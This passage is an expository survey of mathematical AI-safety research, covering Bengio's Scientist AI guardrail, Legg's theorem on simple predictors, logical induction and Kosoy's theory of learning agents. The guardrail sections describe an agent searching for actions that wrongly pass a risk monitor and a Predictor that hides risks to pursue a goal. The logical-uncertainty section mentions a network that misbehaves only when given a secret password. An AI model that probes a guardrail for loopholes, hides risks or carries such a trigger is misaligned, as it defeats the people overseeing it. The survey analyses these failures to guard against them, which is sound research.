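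With 10^30 theories, nobody can add up the flows. The network estimates the flow through each partly built theory, and training corrects these estimates where the flow in differs from the flow out. If the two match everywhere, the samples follow the posterior exactly. Tristan Deleu and colleagues used GFlowNets in 2022 to infer diagrams of cause and effect from data.

But training can check only some of the branches, and the flow through the rest may be wrong. If the network never produces the sensor theory, its probabilities are off by at most about 0.01. That is less than the average error of 0.018 that Agarwal and colleagues reported for a transformer, but omitting the theory lowers the worst-case bound from 0.9 to 0.2. Even a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of missing the theory in 100 samples.

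Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low "temperature" to find risky theories faster, which means raising the scores to a power so that the largest stand out. If the score is the product of posterior and harm probability, the network should sample the kidney theory 65% of the time. Raising that product to the fourth power should increase this to 94%. This helps with the search, but the network must still learn the new scores accurately.

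The theorems assume exact posteriors, so they do not cover these errors. If the network underestimates the posterior of the true theory, that theory can drop out of the plausible set, and the bound may then be lower than the true risk. Bengio and colleagues leave correcting for such errors as an open problem, and they worry that the agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Suppose one candidate action in 10,000 is dangerous and wrongly passes the guardrail. An agent that proposes a few actions at random will probably not find one, but an agent that tries 100,000 will find about ten.

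### Scientist AI

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that makes predictions without taking independent actions (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). He calls the design Scientist AI. It could help with research and also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail and gives a formal argument for its safety.

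The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Its training data present measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and most other text as a record that a certain source said something. A language model trained on a flat-Earth website learns to continue the text, whereas the Predictor would have to estimate whether the Earth is flat and explain why somebody wrote that it is. A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over several sets of them, because summing over all possible explanations would be intractable.

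Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor also estimates the probability of harm with and without the release. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

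This guardrail uses the posterior average of the probability of harm, rather than the probability under the most pessimistic plausible theory. For the insulin dose, it would estimate the risk at 0.028. The safety theorem also measures harm by the posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

The theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that hides risks in pursuit of some goal. To prevent this, the design forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Suppose we group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group when the weights are random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

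probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were 10^(−12) and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many false answers that fit together. If a disaster needed 100 independent errors, each with a probability of 1/10, its probability would be 10^(−100). But a network's errors often have a common cause, and one false belief about a chemical could produce all 100. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards danger, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is reasonable, but an accidental correlation could still be strong. The theorem also leaves out misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data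 or computing power. Such a mistake could easily cause an overdose.

LawZero's case for the design was still mainly theoretical in 2026. The paper lists what sorting facts and claims must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### Missing theories, undefined harm and errors that matter

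A Bayesian system can become very confident in a false theory if the true one is not among the theories it considers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. If the probability of heads is 60% in one theory and 40% in the other, a typical imbalance after 10,000 tosses is 100 more heads than tails or the reverse, which gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for one of the false theories. However long the tossing continues, the learner keeps switching between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

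The 2026 paper makes a missing theory less likely by allowing theories of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. These should include every known scientific model. But allowing so many theories also enlarges the sum the network must approximate and lowers the prior of each long theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope for bounds that need only partial theories, much as a cautious person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong. Kosoy's theory of agents takes another approach to missing hypotheses.

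The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. The 2024 theorems treat harm as a binary event and assume that some source of data carries information about it. The posterior can include several interpretations of a vague instruction, in which case the cautious rule has an advantage over averaging them. Suppose that harm means a patient is hurt under one theory, and that the hospital's records show a patient was hurt under another. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. Both stay plausible if α is small enough, so if tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But this works only if somebody gave the intended meaning a reasonable prior, and the 2024 paper leaves the construction of suitable data to future work.

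Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a poor approximation shows up as higher training loss or greater uncertainty, and that the system can use wide safety margins or decline to answer. They are particularly concerned about confident mistakes, such as a harm estimate below 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%. They prove, under further assumptions, that the share of questions with such mistakes tends to zero as computing power grows.

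That result concerns an average over some distribution of questions, and an agent looking for a loophole will ask unusual ones. The loss may not reveal the problem. It hardly changed when a network estimated the insulin pump's risk of overdose at one in a billion, although the true risk was 50%. Wide margins help with small errors, but no practical margin would have been wide enough to allow for that one.

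*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also objects that the limits of efficient filters prevent a Scientist AI from reliably blocking every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. Bengio accepts that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The 2025 paper questions the need for the untrusted agent if a trusted system of equal ability costs about as much to run.

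The guardrail might need less computation than the agent, because the agent may search through thousands of plans while the guardrail judges only the one it proposes. Checking a solution can take far less computation than finding one, as it does for SAT, but a plan does not in general come with a certificate that it is harmless. If the plan is to install a computer program, for example, the program might do damage only on an input that the guardrail has no efficient way to find.

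## Legg's theorem and the hope for a simple, transparent learner

A guardrail supervises an agent whose workings nobody understands. Some researchers hoped instead to write general intelligence as a short program, so that they could understand every part of it and prove things about it before running it.

### Why a short program seemed safer

The best-known advocate of this approach is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that safety is not a module one can invent later and attach to a finished design. He thought neural networks were a poor starting point because they are opaque and hard to make transparent. In a blog post from the same year, he claimed more broadly that real progress requires understanding what one is trying to make. A commenter in a later LessWrong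 discussion of that post, *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives.

Ten years later MIRI was still looking for a replacement for gradient descent. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) listed "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" among the institute's research themes, and wanted them to be transparent from the start. Software security offers some support for the idea. Verifying an arbitrary program from the internet may be hopeless, but verifying a program can be fairly easy if its programmers restrict themselves to a language designed for proofs.

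The field moved away from simple, transparent learners. *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AIs as "grown, not crafted".

### The sequence that always contradicts the predictor

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on simple learners in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors are programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and always return a guess for the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

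His theorem is that if a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the predictor itself has a complexity of more than n − c, where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor the predictor. The proof builds a sequence that defeats a given predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for a guess before it has seen any bits, and write down the opposite.
2. Show it that bit, ask for the next guess, and write down the opposite again.
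3. Continue forever. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns this sequence.
4. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and c bits of instructions for flipping its guesses. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most the predictor's complexity plus c.
5. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity is then more than n − c.

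Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence it always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of its guess. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it guesses 0, and the next bit is 1. The result is 101010…, an extremely simple sequence.

If c is 100, a predictor of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence of complexity 10,100 or less, and a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have more than 999,900 bits. Random guessing helps little, because one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit the predictor is less likely to guess, which keeps its success rate at about half or below.

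*Solomonoff Induction* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found the underlying conflict when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a logic of induction. We would like a universal predictor to be computable and to learn every computable pattern, but no predictor has both properties. Solomonoff's method has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but it is exempt from Legg's theorem only because no computer can run it.

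The theorem is close to the best possible. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly more than n bits long, about 1,021 plus a constant when n is 1,000. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then follows one whose output matches the data. Without the stored number, it could not determine when to stop waiting for programs that are stuck. But no algorithm can compute this number for every n, so the proof shows that the predictor exists without showing how to write it.

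### Powerful predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Legg also proves that beyond some complexity, we cannot identify these predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose a program searches every possible proof in a consistent formal system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, until it finds a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. It then prints that predictor and stops.

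Let n be a million. The search program has to contain the rules of the formal system and n itself, which takes about 30 bits. If everything except n takes 1,000 bits, 1,030 bits are enough to describe any predictor the search finds. But a predictor this powerful cannot have a description much shorter than a million bits. The search therefore never finds a proof, even though infinitely many predictors have the property. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, this starts to happen when n is around 1,000.

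Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same holds for agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

Legg's incompleteness result means that we cannot prove a predictor learns *everything* up to a high complexity, but a safety proof rarely needs that. For example, a program that caps an insulin pump's dose is still easy to verify even if nobody can prove how well the predictor behind it works. The result is a much greater obstacle to deriving a powerful intelligence from first principles than to proving a particular limit on its behaviour.

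### Does the real world need such predictors?

The theorem covers all sequences up to a given complexity, and critics of the pessimistic reading point out that the real world may produce only a small fraction of them. Some of Legg's other results support these critics by showing that a sequence can be very complex and still easy to learn. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even one that begins with a billion random bits.

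Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Given n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the data. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a long predictor.

But this short predictor is far too slow to use. After 20 bits of data, one guess can take 2^42 steps, or about 73 minutes at a billion steps per second. After 30 bits, it can take 146 years. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because running a predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess takes little longer than running the predictor alone. Every short, fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a short, fast program can print. The majority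 predictor, for example, fails on 101010…. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom generators built from them would defeat every efficient predictor.

A short learner can therefore work well only if its assumptions suit the world it is in. *Solomonoff Induction* similarly argues that no prior is universal and that the assumptions a prior expresses have no absolute justification. For a theory of agents, Kosoy looks for priors that are broad but still efficient to use.

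The laws of physics may be short, but they don't provide a quick way to calculate what a street camera will record tomorrow. The recording also depends on where the camera is and what has happened there, and a predictor has to get this information from somewhere other than the laws. This is a problem for defenders of simple learners who hope that short physical laws make the world predictable.

### How a simple learner becomes complicated

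Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025) that the complexity comes from the world, whichever algorithm one uses. He asks whether the source code of a transparent AI would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, the code would be enormous, because there are many kinds of tyres, some are not black, and muddy ones stop looking black. His cautionary example is Cyc, a project that spent decades writing down common sense by hand. If the code did not include such facts, it would have to define a learning algorithm that finds out about tyres from data. That algorithm might be short and readable, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and the resulting model is still hard to understand.

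A better learning algorithm might store each concept in a known format, so that an inspector could look up what the system has learned about tyres without reading every fact, as in a database with a billion entries. Byrnes's argument does not rule this out, but it shows that short source code alone does not make a learner transparent in this way.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thinks a short program for intelligence is possible but would become opaque as it learned. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), he calls his case "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He draws partly on deep learning, in which fairly simple training code produces extremely complicated networks.

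Legg's theorem fits this experience, because its measure of a predictor's complexity includes everything the predictor contains when it starts to predict. A training script of 1,000 lines might take up 400,000 bits, while a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion. When a language model picks up a new pattern from its prompt, the predictor is the trained network, not the script. Almost all the information in that network came from the training data and the random starting weights. So a simple procedure can produce a predictor far more powerful than any short program, provided that it processes a great deal of data before the predictor is tested.

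Wyeth also argues from compression. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that has learned a lot should look like noise from the outside. This argument is less convincing, because a system does not have to compress perfectly. An encyclopedia is readable partly because it repeats information and explains things in full, and a designer might accept a larger and slower system to make it readable.

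His remaining mathematical reason is Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem, which shows that some computable problems have no fastest algorithm. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs.

A commenter on Wyeth's post sketches how this can happen. In a numbered list of all possible programs, the task for input N includes running program 1 for a huge number of steps, program 2 for far fewer, and so on down to program N. For N = 5, the programs run for 65,536, 16, 4, 2 and 1 steps. A solver that has stored the outcome of program 1 can skip that run, which cuts the total from 65,559 steps to 23. On larger inputs, program 2 then takes up most of the remaining time, so storing its outcome gives another large speedup, and the same process continues without end through the later programs.

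The table has to include facts such as whether program 1 ever stops, and no algorithm can work out such facts for every program. At some point the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove the table correct. The faster solvers still exist, but nobody can prove that they work.

Here, speed comes from a growing list of unexplained facts, much as Wyeth expects of intelligent algorithms. But the problem is artificial, and nobody has shown that predicting the real world is like it.

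### Short code, readable knowledge and a provable objective

People who want a transparent learner may want short source code, learned content that humans can understand, or a proof of the system's goal. Short source code does not guarantee either of the other two.

Suppose a 200-line program trains a network to choose insulin doses by adjusting its million weights to match the doses that doctors gave in past cases. Every line of the program is clear, but nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading the weights. The code also doesn't determine which rule the network will learn. If patients in the records had low blood sugar only at night, a network that reduces the dose when blood sugar is low and one that reduces it at night would match the doctors equally well. For a patient whose blood sugar drops at noon, the network that relies on the time of day may choose an overdose.

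Simplicity in Legg's sense does not make a network's weights easier to interpret. In the parity experiments, one short program can generate the training data and another can train the network. Together with the random seed, these two programs are a short description of the final weights, so the trained network is simple by Legg's measure.

An AI can also have readable knowledge or provable behaviour without having short code. A hand-written rule book with a million entries is long but readable, and some designs for guaranteed safe AI would write the AI's world model as a program that people can inspect. In the original plans for a self-improving AI, the final system could be unreadable, as long as its designers had proved that its goals would stay the same through every rewrite.

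Wyeth concludes that an algorithm is safe only if its objective is safe to optimise, and that a complicated algorithm may be about as safe as an elegant one with the same objective. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to help designers choose the objective wisely. One commenter says that understanding a system often "just means you know how the AI will kill you", though it can also rule out particular failures.

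### Uncertainty about a known computation

Someone who has a network's code and all its weights can still be uncertain about what it will do. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two reasons for such uncertainty. We may know which program a computer is running but not its input, for instance because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the output, for instance if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking for longer can resolve the second kind of uncertainty, but resolving the first requires looking at the coin.

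Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, that follows from mathematics alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be as certain that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Safety researchers became interested in this problem, known as logical or computational uncertainty, because of self-improving AI. A program that writes a smarter successor cannot run all the successor's computations in advance, yet it needs some reason to trust them. Wyeth doubts that this matters much for neural networks. An AI engineer made of trillions of unreadable weights would probably train a new network instead of rewriting itself, and would then face the same alignment problem that human developers face today.

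He also argues that uncertainty about a network's computations is, for practical purposes, ordinary empirical uncertainty. He compares it to that of a neuroscientist who can record a brain in fine detail but lacks the computing power to use all the data in real time. She has to rely on a coarse summary, much as she would if her sensors were coarse. Developers can run a network on any input they choose, but they don't know which inputs it will meet. They can learn about its behaviour through experiments, as other scientists do.

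This seems right for most questions about a network. It is less convincing for a network that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password, because experiments would probably miss the misbehavior even though the weights determine it. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant for such cases.

Wyeth is more sympathetic to applying the theory to an AI that acts as its user would want after longer thought, since such an AI needs some account of how beliefs should change through thinking alone. But he suspects the general problem is about as hard as the major open questions in complexity theory.

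Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the prices should anticipate what it will prove. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that can be generated in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only limited losses.

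Suppose the reasoner always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, although only about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader with $1 could bet a tenth of its money against each statement, waiting for each result before placing the next bet. After 100 digits, ten of them 7s, it would have about $1,850, and its wealth would keep growing. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so if the digits are hard to predict, the inductor's price for such statements must approach 10 cents.

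Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from this criterion. For example, if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, a logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to this well before it could run the program on every input. They also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion.

The logical induction criterion restricts prices only in the long run. It allows a trader to make any finite profit, so one can replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor. If a hospital needs to know by Friday whether its pump's software can deliver an overdose, the criterion guarantees nothing about Friday's price. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently,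 and that it has no way of choosing which questions to work on.

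## Kosoy's theory of agents with efficient learning guarantees

Logical induction concerns beliefs, and its guarantees don't limit how long learning can take. Vanessa Kosoy wants theorems about agents that act, run on a real computer and learn quickly enough for the theorems to be useful. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out a programme for a general mathematical theory of such agents. Her research group, CORAL, wants to use the theory to prove that methods of aligning AI work under well-defined assumptions, according to the funding application *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*.

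As with a proof in cryptography, engineers would still have to check that the theorem's assumptions hold for the actual system.

### AIXI and small decision processes

The programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent observes, including its rewards. As in Solomonoff induction, a program p of ℓ(p) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). AIXI follows the policy π with the largest value of

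Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × (total reward that π earns in p)

where the sum runs over all programs that fit the observations so far.

Suppose only two programs still fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns 1 in the first program and nothing in the second, while action B earns nothing in the first and 10 in the second. AIXI chooses B, because B's expected reward is 2 and A's is 0.8.

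AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction, and limiting the programs' running time again leaves exponentially many of them to search. AIXI also has to plan. With two actions and two observations available at each step, there are 4^20 (about 10^12) possible histories over 20 steps. According to Kosoy, time-limited versions of AIXI typically remain intractable.

Small Markov decision processes, or MDPs, are at the other extreme. In each state of an MDP, the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A computer can find the best policy for a known MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, and efficient algorithms can learn an unknown one if it has no irreversible steps. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that state-of-the-art learning algorithms typically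 assume an MDP in which the agent can keep returning to every state.

This is too restrictive for the real world, where some mistakes are permanent. The number of states is also a problem. A room with 100 objects, each in one of two conditions, has about 10^30 states, which is too many for an algorithm to treat separately. Most tractable priors over MDPs also don't assign higher probability to simpler explanations.

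### Traps

A Bayesian agent does well on average over the environments in its prior, but it acts in only one of them, so Kosoy wants a separate guarantee for each possible environment. This guarantee is usually a bound on regret, which is the reward the agent loses over T steps compared with the best policy for its actual environment. If an agent's regret is at most √T in every environment of some class, it loses at most 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps, or an average of 0.01 per step. Over a million steps, the average loss is at most 0.001 per step.

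A trap makes such a bound impossible. Suppose that in one environment, pressing button A gives a reward of 0 forever and pressing button B gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. The agent learns which environment it is in only after pressing a button, when it is too late to use the information. If it presses A with probability q, its expected regret is qT in the first environment and (1 − q)T in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them.

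An agent with a prior over the two environments could still choose the better gamble. But Kosoy points out that with traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. The formula used earlier shows how planning can become hard:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Suppose an agent permanently sets a, b and c to true or false, one after another. There are three equally likely worlds, one for each clause. The agent wins as soon as its choices make that world's clause true, and loses for good if it has not won after the last choice. Each world has only five states (choosing a, choosing b, choosing c, won and lost), and an agent that knows which world it is in can easily win. An agent that doesn't know can be sure of winning only if it satisfies every clause, which it can do by setting a to true, b to false and c to true.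 If we add the two clauses that make the formula unsatisfiable, there are five worlds, and no plan wins in more than four. A plan that always wins exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an algorithm that always finds the best plan for such games can be used to solve SAT.

The problem here is hard because losing is irreversible. If the agent could start again, it would satisfy a different clause on each attempt and soon win.

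Kosoy suggests studying how closely an efficient planner can approximate the best gamble. For some problems the exact limit is known. When each clause has three different variables, random choices win in 7/8 of the worlds on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some plan wins in every world.

Another approach starts from actions people already know are safe. Trying these may reveal further safe actions, and the guarantee compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could discover this way. For example, an insulin pump might begin with very small doses and use the patient's response to decide whether slightly larger ones are safe. But under a rich prior, the agent can never be quite sure that a new action is safe.

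The most ambitious proposal is the metacognitive agent, which can run programs and observe their outputs as well as act on the outside world. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment freely with computations even if the outside world contains traps. It could then use what it learns to plan better, and perhaps to improve its own learning algorithm. It would choose which computations to run, whereas a logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems. Kosoy also wants the guarantee to cover the agent's rewards as well as its beliefs.

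One possible starting point is an existing method for identifying an unknown automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The learner can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and gets a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong automaton. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of states.

However, practice with computations cannot remove NP-hardness. It helps only if the agent's planning problems have something in common, so an agent facing arbitrary formulas in the game above would still have to solve SAT. Some programs might also do harm, such as by exploiting a hardware flaw. Kosoy wrote in a later comment that a detailed analysis of metacognitive agents was still pending.

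### Password games

Some simple environments are hard to learn even without traps. Suppose an agent types an n-bit password into a terminal, one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one leads to a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays. The agent can always restart, so no step is irreversible. Describing the environment completely takes little more than the n bits of the password.

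The agent can only guess, which takes on the order of 2^n attempts. For n = 20 there are about a million passwords, and for n = 40 about a trillion. So no regret bound that covers every environment of this kind can be polynomial in the length of the environment's description. One might have hoped for a polynomial bound, because that length seems to measure how much the agent has to learn.

Kosoy responds by separating two kinds of information in a description. The rules of the terminal have structure that a learner can discover from experience, but the password is random, and no method can infer it. In algorithmic statistics, a branch of information theory, the amount of structured information is called sophistication. She hopes to prove regret bounds that treat the two parts differently, so that an agent counts as a good learner if it learns the structure quickly, even if it never finds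 the password. Any stronger guarantee would have to exclude environments with passwords, which are common in the real world.

### A prior that is both rich and cheap

AIXI's programs can describe almost anything but are impossible to work with, and small MDPs have the opposite problem. Kosoy is looking for something in between, which she calls a frugal universal prior. It should meet four requirements:

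1. It gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. It includes models sophisticated enough for the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, measured in the length of the agent's history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

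The second and third requirements are in tension, because a model can be easy to simulate and still hard to plan in. For example, if the agent sees only part of the state, simulating the environment takes polynomial time, but finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, as is deciding who wins the formula game.

Kosoy hopes to satisfy both by exploiting the way the world divides into parts. This requires a language whose rules for combining small models into large ones keep planning computationally efficient. Her most developed candidate is compositional polytope-MDPs, which has two such rules.

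The first rule combines parts that do not interact, each of which changes at its own times. Thirty parts with ten states each have 10^30 joint states, but describing them requires listing only the 300 states of the individual parts.

The second rule joins a slow process to several fast ones. The state of the slow process determines which fast process is running. The slow process changes only occasionally, and the probabilities of its next state depend on how often the agent was in each fast state and what it did there since the last slow change.

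For example, suppose a delivery robot is either in good condition or worn out. In good condition, it can spend up to 20% of its time on maintenance, and it delivers ten parcels an hour the rest of the time. Its chance of wearing out each month is 20% with no maintenance and falls linearly to zero with the full amount. When worn out, it delivers two parcels an hour and has a 10% chance each month of being completely repaired. Without maintenance, it is in good condition a third of the time and averages 4.7 parcels an hour. With full maintenance, it stays in good condition and averages eight.

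The possible long-run frequencies of states and actions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. In this example, it is the line segment from 0% to 20% maintenance. Because the slow probabilities and the rewards vary linearly with these frequencies, some corner is always optimal, and linear programming can find it without trying every combination. With several levels of fast and slow processes, the planner can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

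This structure also explains why the robot should care about maintenance, which earns nothing directly. The reason to do maintenance in the fast process comes from the slow process, and Kosoy sees this as a natural definition of instrumental value.

The language meets the third requirement, but Kosoy lists regret bounds for it as future work, first for any algorithm and then for efficient ones. Two rules are also too few to describe a world in which most things affect each other at similar speeds. Adding rules would make the language richer but might make planning hard again.

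Her other candidates are less developed. String machines use diagrams from category theory to build automata out of smaller ones. The full version can express any computer program, so it would need restrictions, and it isn't yet clear which ones keep planning efficient. Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with a kind of imprecise probability, but nobody has fully defined the meaning of its formulas. There are hints that one simple version might be easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

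Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning, including transformers, already learns something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of why deep learning works would be another way to find it. She gives this route lower priority because it already gets a lot of attention from academic researchers, and because a breakthrough could make AI more capable, which might increase the risks she wants to reduce.

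Both reasons are understandable, but a theorem about a new learner helps only if somebody builds that learner and it can compete, while a theorem about transformers would apply to systems that companies already use. The prior would also need a selective definition of simplicity, because gradient descent does so badly on large parities.

### Worlds the agent cannot model

A regret bound usually assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This is unrealistic for an agent with finite computing power, because the world is more complicated than any model it can run. Other agents are especially hard to model. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ends.

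Learning theorists call such a problem nonrealizable. A Bayesian learner can then behave badly, as did the one that kept switching between two false theories about a fair coin. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, as a way to deal with nonrealizability.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can therefore describe one regularity in the world and leave everything else open. The agent judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, as if an adversary had chosen it, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. For a hypothesis H, this gives the value

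V(H) = max over policies π of (min over distributions μ in H of the expected reward of π under μ)

Suppose an agent earns one point for each bit it predicts correctly. Every second bit copies the bit before it, and the remaining bits come from a process too complicated to model. A hypothesis H can include the copying rule and allow any behaviour for the other bits. If the agent uses the rule where it applies and guesses by coin toss elsewhere, its expected score is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75 points per bit, whatever the complicated process does. No policy can guarantee a higher expected score, because the other bits might be random, so V(H) is 0.75.

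At first the agent doesn't know which of its hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian regret bound limits how far its total reward can fall below V(H) times the number of steps if H is true. With a regret of at most 200 over 10,000 bits, the agent expects at least 7,300 points, even though it has no correct model of half the bits.

A more conventional approach compares the agent with the hypothesis closest to the truth and allows an extra loss proportional to that hypothesis's distance from the truth. If that loss is 0.01 points per step, it adds up to 10,000 points over a million steps. Kosoy describes how to express this kind of guarantee in infra-Bayesian terms too, by constructing suitable hypotheses.

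The infra-Bayesian approach does not automatically save computing time. Planning for a single distribution can already be hard, and an infra-Bayesian agent has to consider the worst case over many distributions.

### Which of the new algorithms are efficient?

Kosoy and her collaborators have published several results since 2024. Some show only that an agent can learn from a reasonable amount of experience, while others also bound the computing time it needs.

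*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), by Kosoy, applies infra-Bayesian ideas to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machine arms. Each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, and the agent knows only a class of hypotheses about what these sets are. The paper gives an algorithm and an upper bound on its regret, with a separate bound for when one arm is clearly better than the others. It also proves lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm in some cases. These results establish only sample efficiency, and the agenda lists the computational complexity of learning in this setting as an open question.

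A more general theory followed in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity that measures how costly it is to learn by acting. Suppose the agent's current best estimate is a model M̄, but the truth might be another model M. For a given way of choosing actions, one calculates

(best reward possible under M) − (expected reward under M̄) − γ × (how clearly the actions would reveal that M̄ is wrong)

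One then takes the worst M and looks for the way of choosing actions that minimizes this worst case. The number γ sets how much weight the information gets. If the result is small, any mistake that would lose the agent much reward also produces evidence that helps correct it. This theory too is about sample efficiency, since the coefficient measures how much an agent can learn from its experience, not how long the calculation takes. Finding the best way of choosing actions means searching over all such ways and all the models, which may be infeasible for a rich class.

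Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a learner that may predict several labels at once. For example, a forecaster might say that a cloudy day will bring either rain or more cloud. The prediction counts as correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true rule forbids, so the learner cannot succeed by listing every possibility. For any class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, ignoring logarithmic factors. This includes classes that no efficient algorithm can handle, so the result doesn't imply that learning is computationally efficient.

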